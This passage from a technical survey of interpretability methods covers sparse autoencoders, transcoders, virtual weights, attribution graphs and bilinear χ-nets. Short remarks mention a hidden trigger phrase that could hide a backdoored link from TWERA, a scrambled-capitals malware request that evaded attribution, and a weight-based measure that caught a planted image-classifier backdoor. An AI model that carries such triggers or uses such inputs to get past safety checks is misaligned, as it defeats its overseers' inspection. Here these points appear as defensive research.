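Even on familiar text, the reconstruction is never perfect. If r is the part of the input that the SAE misses, then a bilinear layer's output is

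xᵀQx = x̂ᵀQx̂ + 2x̂ᵀQr + rᵀQr

and the table of features covers only the first of the three terms. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, calculate how much error this adds to the products that such a layer uses. If x and x̂ have length 1 and the squared error is s, the squared error in the products is 2s − s²/2, or roughly double. An error of 15% in the activations becomes about 29%.

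To detect this, we can put the reconstruction into the running network and measure how much the network's loss rises. But the average rise can be small even when the reconstruction leaves out something important. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes trained on SAE reconstructions were clearly worse at recognising harmful requests in new kinds of prompt than probes trained on the original activations. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that mattered for this task.

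### Splitting, composition and absorption

In larger dictionaries, several narrower features often replace one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example in which a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting makes the table of weights longer without describing any additional computation. If a negation feature splits into three and a sentiment feature into four, one interaction becomes twelve, and a reader has to notice that all twelve are the same interaction.

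Larger dictionaries also contain features that smaller ones lack. To identify them, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. A feature carried new information if it improved the reconstruction, whereas a worse reconstruction meant the smaller SAE already had something similar. Features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction. For instance, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure" whose nearest matches in an SAE with 768 features had a similarity of only about 0.3.

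Even a very large dictionary is unlikely to contain all the right features, because combining features that are really separate can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions. On a blue square, two separate features at strength 1 incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn the six basic features, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations instead.

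Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. To test such breakdowns, they gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdowns were incomplete.

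Absorption is harder to notice. A dictionary might have a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Since "lion" already implies the first letter, the SAE can activate fewer features by leaving the general one off for that word. Someone who reads the weights of the "starts with L" feature would then get a sensible explanation with an unexplained exception, because for "lion" the same computation runs through the "lion" feature. The sign of absorption is a general feature that stays inactive on inputs that fit its label.

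Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Smith and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs, which modify the SAE's loss, as substantial progress on absorption and combined features. This may improve the labels, but nobody has shown that there is one correct dictionary.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two SAEs can also differ when everything except the random starting point is the same. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found its training runs robust to a change of seed, but Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested larger dictionaries and found much less agreement. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions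 both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same partner. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features for an MLP layer in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for one in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. SAEs agreed less when they had larger dictionaries or more active features, and more when they were trained longer. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, which may be one reason the earlier results were better.

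Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but it comes from a different model, a smaller dictionary and a matching rule that uses only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a separate, smaller group reappeared in almost none.

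The unstable features mattered much less than the stable ones. They were active less than half as often, so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Deleting the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Unstable features also tended to be about surface details like punctuation and word fragments.

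The individual unstable features changed from run to run, but they spanned much the same space. This is the problem of arbitrary axes again, and the axes seem to vary with the seed. The difference doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know what passes through the whole space. But the entries for individual unstable features depend on the seed, so it would be a mistake to explain them one by one. Training a second SAE and keeping only the features that reappear is an easy precaution.

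### Good scores from partly random dictionaries

Even a feature that reappears in every run might not be one the network uses. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The data had 3,200 true features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active on each sample. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 true features had a close match in its dictionary. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features.

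Real features vary a lot in how often they occur. When the artificial features also varied in frequency, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types, including Matryoshka SAEs, recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most common. TopK was the most accurate type here but the less consistent type in Paulo and Belrose's comparison, so agreement between seeds is not a reliable guide to accuracy.

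Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of their parts at or near random values. These did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on standard tests:

| test | partly random | fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

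This shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence for a good dictionary, but not that trained dictionaries are random. One of the baselines let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its starting point, so it can learn a lot.

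### How far researchers still rely on SAEs

By 2025, some of the researchers who had put the most work into SAEs were losing confidence in them. Smith and colleagues had hoped that a few SAE features would detect harmful requests more reliably than a linear probe, since meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. A single feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but on new kinds of prompts they did distinctly worse than the linear probe, which was nearly perfect. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority but keep using them as a tool.

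They did find SAEs useful for noticing flaws in their own data. The SAE features made it obvious that some of the harmless prompts were formatted differently from the harmful ones. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods. In a post about the same work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote of SAEs that there was "not yet much evidence that they are useful in their current form".

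Researchers haven't abandoned SAEs. In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues call them a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, and Korznikov and colleagues propose using their partly random baselines to check future SAEs.

Most of the negative results also concern probing, which needs a feature that matches a concept chosen in advance, such as harmful intent. Reading weights instead requires features that make the layer's computation simple to describe, and an SAE might provide these even if none of them means "harmful". The experiment on training length is some evidence that it can. If almost any set of directions gave simple interaction matrices, the briefly trained SAE should have done about as well as the others, but its correlations were far lower. A comparison with random dictionaries would test this more directly.

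### Dictionaries one can analyse without inputs

An ordinary SAE is a nonlinear network, so its features have some of the same problems as the layer they label. Two features with similar decoder directions can behave very differently if their encoders differ, and in a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active depends on how strong all the others are. One has to run inputs through the SAE to find out what a feature does.

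Dooms and Gauderis try to fix this by building the dictionary from bilinear features. Each feature has two directions, l and r, and its strength is

z = (l·x)(r·x)

The feature has no ReLU or threshold, so the matrix lrᵀ fully describes what the feature responds to. The matrix for any weighted sum of features is the same weighted sum of their matrices, and one can eigendecompose it as with any bilinear layer.

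The autoencoder doesn't reconstruct x. It reconstructs X, the table of all products of two coordinates of x, as a weighted sum of the features' matrices:

X̂ = z₁l₁r₁ᵀ + z₂l₂r₂ᵀ + …

The model they studied, Qwen3-0.6B, has activations with 1,024 dimensions, so X has over a million entries, and it would be slow to write them all out for every token. They avoid this by expanding the squared error. With x scaled to length 1, the error is

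zᵀKz − 2zᵀz + 1

where K has one entry for each pair of features, equal to (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ). The two tables of products never have to be written out. A basic version with 16,384 features trained in about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

The sparsity term is different too. The usual penalty falls when strengths shrink, which can push features towards never being active. Dooms and Gauderis instead measure how evenly each feature's activity is spread over n inputs:

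density = (‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1)

Here z lists one feature's strengths on those inputs, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their sizes and ‖z‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four inputs, the strengths (1, 0, 0, 0) give a density of 0 and (1, 1, 1, 1) give a density of 1. Scaling all the strengths equally doesn't change the density, so the SAE can't lower the penalty by shrinking them all. Increasing the penalty's weight reduced the density from 0.6 to 0.2 with no loss of accuracy.

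One benefit is that two of these autoencoders can be compared exactly from their weights. Basic versions trained from different seeds were over 99% similar as whole functions. Individual features matched less well, at 0.5 to 0.6 between autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. These low scores partly reflect the measure, which gives only 0.65 to 0.8 when an autoencoder is compared with itself. Dooms and Gauderis argue that similarity between whole functions matters more, since bilinear features can still be analysed after they are rotated or combined. That is true mathematically, but a person reading a table of weights still needs names for particular rows, and a rotated feature may not have one.

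The researchers also used the weights to look for groups of features that work together, and found curved shapes that no single direction could describe. In one, the first digits of years form a circle. They inspected about 50 candidates and found some nonlinear structure in roughly half, but the published examples are cherry-picked. The weights identify the subspace, but the researchers still had to project real activations onto it to see what it represented. They also needed activations to train the autoencoder, so the method avoids data only when analyzing the dictionary.

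However, these features can't distinguish an activation x from −x, because both have the same products. They also have no sharp boundary between on and off, although in practice they are close to zero on most inputs.

In principle, these dictionaries suit bilinear layers well because a bilinear layer's output is a weighted sum of the entries of X. If we replace X with its reconstruction, each feature contributes its strength times a single number, lᵀQr, so the table of pairs shrinks to a list with one weight per feature. Dooms and Gauderis suggest mapping the features of one autoencoder onto those of the next to trace a computation through several layers, but leave this to future work.

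## Replacing layers with transcoders and reading the replacement's weights

Dictionaries on both sides of a bilinear layer turn its weights into a table of feature interactions. This doesn't work for an ordinary MLP layer, because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and a feature is usually spread over many neurons. As a result, no fixed number describes how a feature before the layer affects a feature after it. One workaround is to train a second network to imitate the layer and read that network's weights instead.

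A transcoder is an MLP trained to imitate one of the network's MLP layers. It has many more hidden units than the original layer, but only a few are active on any input. Its weights come from a separate training run on the network's activations, unlike the weights in the bilinear table, which belonged to the network itself, so someone could read a transcoder's weights perfectly and still be wrong about the network.

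### Training the imitation

A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but it has to reproduce something different. It takes the MLP layer's input x, and its own output ŷ should match the layer's output. Training minimises the average of

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Each hidden unit is a feature with a strength z, an encoder vector e that determines what activates it, and a decoder vector f that it adds to the residual stream when it is active.

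Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. To test whether the features were interpretable, they mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from the same layer and labelled them without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. With the same number of active features, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs. However, they tuned the learning rate on the transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

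### The weight between two features

Suppose feature s is in the transcoder for layer 3 and feature t is in the one for layer 7. When s has strength z_s, it adds z_s f_s to the residual stream. The stream is a sum, so this term is still there when layer 7 reads it. Feature t multiplies everything in the stream by its encoder vector e_t, so the part of its pre-activation that comes directly from s is

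z_s (f_s · e_t)

The dot product f_s · e_t depends only on the transcoders' weights and is the same on every input. The strength z_s depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5 and s has strength 4, then s adds 2 to the pre-activation of t. (In a model with layer normalisation, one also has to divide by a number that varies with the input.)

The dot product acts like a weight between two neurons in adjacent layers, so researchers call it a virtual weight. It covers only the direct effect of feature s on feature t. Feature s may also affect t through features in layers 4 to 6, and tracing those effects requires following several virtual weights in a row.

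The same calculation works for input tokens. Multiplying the embedding matrix by a feature's encoder vector gives a score for how strongly each token directly activates the feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. They found this without running the model on any text, although training the transcoder had required a lot of text.

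### Links computed from gradients

Before transcoders, researchers linked SAE features on either side of an MLP by measuring how a small change in the earlier feature would change the later one on a given input. Multiplying this gradient by the earlier feature's activation estimates its contribution to the later feature. This method uses the real MLP rather than an approximation of it.

But the effect of one input to a ReLU neuron can depend on the others, so the gradient changes from text to text and we can't infer a general rule from one text. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a Polish surname feature that activates some later feature on one text. From that text alone, we wouldn't know whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature has no such effect on some other texts.

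The Jacobian is the table of gradients of each later feature with respect to each earlier one. Jacobian SAEs are dictionaries trained with an extra penalty on the entries of this table, so that each later feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This makes the table easier to read on a given input, but the entries can still vary between inputs, so a reader who wants a general rule has to check how much they do.

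### Features that write to several layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature often appears many times. In many models, the residual stream grows in norm from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks the influence of anything written early. Later layers have to write information again more strongly to keep it available. Each layer's transcoder learns its own feature for the repeated information, so a path through the network may consist largely of copies of the same feature.

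Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by using a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads from one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for the output of every later MLP. The imitation of layer 7's output is then a sum over active features from layers 1 to 7. The virtual weight between two features becomes

V = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for layers before t) · e_t

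On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1. On an analogy like this one, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, trained their largest cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model:

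| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| features | 10 million | 30 million |
| average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Replacing all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the cross-layer transcoder produced a model that chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was deliberately hard, because it excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is leaving out a lot.

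The extra decoder vectors increase the compute needed for training. For the same number of features, a cross-layer transcoder has more decoder parameters than per-layer transcoders by a factor of roughly half the number of layers, or about nine for an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 GPU would take about 210 hours for two million features on a two-billion-parameter model, and 3,844 hours for five million features on a nine-billion-parameter model. They found that cross-layer transcoders did as well as per-layer ones or better with the same training compute, because the cross-layer ones needed fewer features. They expect per-layer transcoders to give useful results too.

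### Large weights that do nothing

Because of interference, the largest virtual weights are not reliably the most important ones. For example, suppose a feature for Arabic text has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), and a later feature for names of games has encoder vector (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, and the virtual weight between the features is their dot product, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Suppose also that the two features are never active together. When the game feature is active, the Arabic feature's activation is 0, so it contributes 0 × 0.96 = 0. When the Arabic feature is active, it pushes the game feature up, but other inputs and the bias keep the game feature off. The link therefore never affects the output.

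Ameisen and colleagues saw this with a real feature that makes the model name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They also checked which pairs in a sample of features were ever active together on about 150 million tokens. Even among extremely large positive weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together. Some of these pairs may be active together on rarer text, so this suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

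To filter out such links, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. The version they preferred, target-weighted expected residual attribution or TWERA, is

TWERA = V × (average of z_s z_t) / (average of z_t)

This is the average contribution of s to t, counting inputs where t is stronger more heavily. Here are three made-up links to the game feature:

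| source | V | when the source is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic text | 0.96 | never with the game feature | 0 |
| playing cards | 0.1 | at strength 5 whenever the game feature is active | 0.5 |
| "don't name a game" | −0.9 | never with the game feature, because it switches it off | 0 |

The first two results are what we want. The third is a serious mistake, because this link may be why the model avoids naming a game. Ameisen and colleagues list inhibition among the method's weaknesses. They also found that many tiny virtual weights got high scores just because the features were often active together. Still, the filtered list for their game feature was much easier to interpret than the original.

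A virtual weight is the same on every input, but its TWERA depends on the text used to calculate the averages, so this approach no longer relies on the weights alone. If two features are active together only after a secret trigger phrase, and that text doesn't contain the phrase, the link between them will look like interference under TWERA.

### Separating real weights from interference

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference in a network where they knew which weights should be there. They trained the network to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and recover them. This task in effect requires connecting each feature only to itself, so any weight between two different features is interference.

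They trained the network twice from different random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests retraining as a way to tell the two kinds of weight apart, though in a real model one would first have to match the features between runs. A more complicated network, which stored 128 features in 16 dimensions, was closer to what researchers see in language models. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

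One principled test is to remove a weight and see whether the network's loss rises. If it doesn't, the weight is interference. But ten million features have about 50 trillion pairs, far too many to test one at a time, so Olah and colleagues compared measures that take less compute, including some similar to TWERA. These did reasonably well at keeping the weights that mattered most, but the researchers describe the whole note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

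*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) applies the test to a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token "IN" should lead to "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only have made predictions worse. A badly labelled feature cannot explain the weight, because it connects two tokens.

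The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They ranked the weights by their estimated effect on the model's output. Deleting the bottom 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting the bottom 85% raised it by 0.07. Ranking the weights by size instead gave much worse results.

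That left about 50 million weights in a one-layer model. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights helped on average, so even a perfect test for interference would leave far too many to read. Keeping 90% of the total benefit might take only 2.4% of the weights, but that is still about 8 million, nearly three times as many as the original model had. This suggests that interference is only part of the problem and tokens and transcoder features may be the wrong units for a short description of this model. Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by training cross-layer transcoders in which each feature can connect to only a few earlier ones.

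### A circuit for addition

Another way to reduce interference is to study only the features that matter for one task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for sums of two numbers below 100 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only 10,000 such sums exist, so they could plot exactly which ones activated each feature.

For 36 + 59, one set of features computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for "6 + 9", which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another set estimates the sum at about 92, and combining the two results gives 95.

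The intermediate "6 + 9" feature may look unnecessary, but a feature can't recognise sums in one step. Before the nonlinearity, its value p is a constant plus one amount for each number, so

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network has to recognise particular pairs first and then combine them.

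The virtual weights showed the same structure across all the sums. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both connected to features for answers ending in 5, and most of the other links made sense too. To test the circuit, the researchers set the features for the final 6 to the negative of their normal strength. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. So the two paths are real, but the explanation doesn't predict every answer.

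### Why attention patterns stay fixed

So far, the links have stayed within one position in the text. A feature can also affect a later position through an attention head. If the head gives the earlier position a share A of its attention, the contribution is

A × z_s × (e_t · Wf_s)

where W is the matrix that determines what the head copies. The softmax makes A depend on the rest of the text, but everything else here is simple multiplication. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat A as known, as Elhage and colleagues did. They run the model on one prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and hold them fixed.

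As Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, a local replacement model adds back the transcoder's reconstruction errors on a given prompt, so that the MLP outputs are the same as in the original model. This guarantees that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

The result is an attribution graph, which shows how tokens, active features and errors contribute to one another and to the output. Every link is a fixed weight multiplied by a strength. A graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs and lets users test them by changing a feature's strength.

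Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show how the model computes them. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Ameisen and colleagues' graph showed that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It left out the matching of the current "Aunt" with the earlier one, which is the step that makes an induction head work. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but didn't show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year.

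In principle, the attention score before the softmax can be split into pairs of features, one from each position, just as a bilinear layer can. But if each position has 100 active features, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Bushnaq and colleagues see the difficulty of using one method for both attention layers and MLPs as a general problem with activation-based decomposition.

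Errors can also stop a graph from explaining anything, because each error enters the graph as an input with no traced cause. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly everything on the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Safety researchers often care most about unusual inputs like this.

### The same outputs from a different algorithm

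Even a transcoder with no errors on its training data might misrepresent how the network works. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) argues that a decomposition can reproduce activations almost perfectly and still implement a different algorithm from the original network.

A small example shows how the sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose a layer takes three inputs and outputs the absolute value of each. In the training data, usually one input is 1 or −1 and the other two are 0, but (1, 1, 1) is also common, perhaps because many documents repeat the passage that produces it.

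A faithful transcoder has six features: ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), and the same pair for x₂ and x₃. On (1, 1, 1), three of them are active at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 3λ. A different transcoder could memorise this common input with one feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), that writes (1, 1, 1). It would also replace ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 0.5), which is off on the common input, and do the same for x₂ and x₃. If decoder vectors have length 1, its penalty on (1, 1, 1) is about 1.7λ.

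| input | in the training data? | real layer | memorising transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | yes | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, −1, 0) | yes | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | yes | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | no | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Both transcoders match the layer perfectly on the training data, but training selects the one that memorises. Someone reading its weights would wrongly conclude that the layer has a special detector for the common input.

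One reply is that a transcoder has little room to diverge, because it must match the real activations after every layer and not just the final output. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this and a broad training dataset reduce the problem, but say neither guarantees faithfulness. The example above also shows that a transcoder can go wrong within a single layer.

Cross-layer transcoders have more room than per-layer ones to match a network's outputs without following its steps. Suppose a network takes four inputs a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. Its first layer computes ab and cd, and its second multiplies them to get abcd. A cross-layer transcoder could produce the correct results for both layers with 16 features in the first layer, one for each combination of inputs. Only one feature would be active at a time, which the sparsity penalty may favour, but the explanation would leave out the second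 layer's multiplication. Ameisen and colleagues point out a similar risk in their Copenhagen example, where per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the real model does this, the cross-layer transcoder's shorter path is unfaithful.

The best available reply is to test whether the transcoder still matches the layer when something changes. In the absolute-value example, the memorising transcoder matches the layer exactly on the common input. But when x₁ is lowered from 1 to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.95, 0.95).

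Ameisen and colleagues ran tests like this on the 18-layer model. They removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The two had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

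These results are better evidence for short paths than for long ones. They are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because changing a feature is almost certain to have the predicted direct effect when the attention patterns are fixed. The more important test is whether the indirect effects also match the predictions. The researchers often had to push features well beyond zero to change the model's answer, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

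Perturbation tests still depend on the inputs someone chooses. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose a similarity measure that uses only weights. It equals 1 only if two networks compute the same function on every input, apart from a positive scale factor. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9, and the measure detected the change without using any picture that contained the diamond. The measure works only on networks built from operations such as bilinear layers, so it can't check a ReLU transcoder against an ordinary MLP.

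## Building networks whose layers can be read together

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders help researchers interpret a network that is already trained. Those who control the training can instead build a network that needs no dictionary because its weights are easier to read. Some use only operations that they can multiply out exactly, which lets them analyse several layers as one. Others keep the usual operations but force most of the weights to zero, which leaves few connections to follow.

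### A tree of bilinear layers

A χ-net is a stack of bilinear layers between an embedding matrix and an unembedding matrix. Dooms and colleagues proposed it and took the name from "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable". They append a constant 1 to the input because a network with L layers could otherwise compute only products of exactly 2^L inputs, and real problems often depend on simpler terms.

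A bilinear layer uses its input twice, so we can picture it as having two equal inputs, each from its own copy of the layer below. A three-layer χ-net then unfolds into a tree with one copy of the third layer at the top, two of the second, four of the first and eight of the embedding. All copies of a layer have the same weights.

The tree is useful for analysis because it describes the whole network as one function that is linear in each of its eight inputs. Running the network doesn't require the tree, only computing each layer once. The function's full table of weights is far too large to write out, but one can calculate some of its properties by working through the tree one layer at a time.

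### How ODT ranks hidden directions

ODT stands for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation. It aims to do for a whole χ-net what SVD does for a single matrix:

1. **Orthogonalise, from the input up.** Split each layer's weights into two factors, R and Q, where the rows of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Keep Q as the layer and multiply R into the next layer. In the end, everything that isn't orthonormal is in the unembedding matrix.
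2. **Compute Gram matrices, from the output down.** Each hidden space gets a square table, called a Gram matrix, that measures how much its directions contribute to the size of the whole network's table of weights. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
3. **Diagonalise.** The eigenvectors of each Gram matrix become the new axes of that hidden space, and the eigenvalues rank them.
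4. **Truncate.** Drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues and merge the remaining axes into the layers on either side.

The first three steps don't change the network's output on any input.

In the earlier example, the first layer's strongest direction hardly mattered to the network. The same can happen when the second layer is bilinear. Suppose the embedding turns two inputs a and b into h₁ = 10a and h₂ = b, and the bilinear layer computes y = 0.001h₁² + 5h₂². Step 1 shrinks h₁ to a and moves the factor of 10 into the bilinear layer. That layer uses its input twice, so the factor counts twice, and the weight on h₁² becomes 0.001 × 10 × 10 = 0.1. The Gram matrix for the hidden space has the squares of the two weights, 0.01 and 25, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. h₂ is therefore by far the more important direction, and dropping h₁ changes the network's table by only about 2%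 of its size.

Step 1 also makes step 2 computationally feasible. Calculating a Gram matrix means multiplying the tree by its mirror image. Orthonormal layers cancel with their mirror images, which removes the side branches and everything below the hidden space, leaving only the layers above it.

ODT uses no data, which is appealing but means it can drop a term that contributes more on real inputs than the one it keeps. In the example, if a is usually about 10 and b about 1, the dropped term contributes about 10 to the output and the remaining term only about 5. Dooms and colleagues say they are working on ways to include the dataset's statistics in the decomposition.

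### The error bound and the cost

One can choose in advance how much truncation may change the network's table, such as by at most 10% of its size. The tree of a three-layer χ-net contains 15 hidden spaces (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), so the change stays within this limit if each space loses at most a fifteenth of 10% squared, or about 0.07%, of its squared size.

This bounds the change in the weights but not the drop in accuracy, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the network's loss to future work. One can bound how far an output moves, but for a three-layer network that bound grows with the eighth power of the input's length, so doubling that length makes the guarantee 256 times weaker.

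For a network with L layers of width h, ODT takes time proportional to L·h⁴ and memory proportional to h³, so both grow much faster with width than with depth. At a width of 256, h³ is about 17 million numbers. At 4,096, a width found in mid-sized language models, it is about 69 billion, or 275 gigabytes at four bytes each. Dooms and colleagues expect memory to be the main bottleneck for wide models.

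### Reading a three-layer digit classifier

Their main experiment used SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cropped from Google Street View photographs. It is a harder version of MNIST, because the digits vary more and often have parts of other digits beside them. The team converted the images to grey and added random noise during training. They compared χ-nets with ReLU networks at four depths:

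| bilinear or ReLU layers | χ-net accuracy | ReLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points behind the ReLU networks, a modest sacrifice if their weights are easier to read. Dooms and colleagues also found that ReLU networks improved with longer training, while χ-nets sometimes didn't, so more training on the same images may not close the gap.

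They then applied ODT to the three-layer network. Removing about 70% of its hidden dimensions didn't reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it only slightly. Strangely, the loss dipped at around 90%. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations, and that removing only part of the tail does more harm than removing all of it.

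The difference from SVD is large. This table gives the effective dimension of each hidden space, which is low when a few directions account for most of its size:

| hidden space | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| after the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| after layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| after layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| after layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The network's short description is visible only when the ranking takes into account what later layers do with each direction.

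These figures make the network look somewhat simpler than it is. A space with 256 dimensions still has about 77 after losing 70% of them, and about 26 after losing 90%. So keeping only 2 to 13 directions per space would probably have reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Two layers that are almost linear

ODT also showed that the network makes little use of its depth. In the first two layers, pairs that include the constant 1 account for about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. These pairs give linear terms, so the two layers mostly add up directions from the layer below. Nearly all the multiplication happens in the third layer.

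This makes the low effective dimensions less surprising, since they include the constant as one of the directions. When Dooms and colleagues left the constant out, the effective dimension was about 14 in every hidden space. That is still far below the figures for SVD, so there is still an advantage over layer-by-layer analysis, but it is smaller than it appears from the first two rows.

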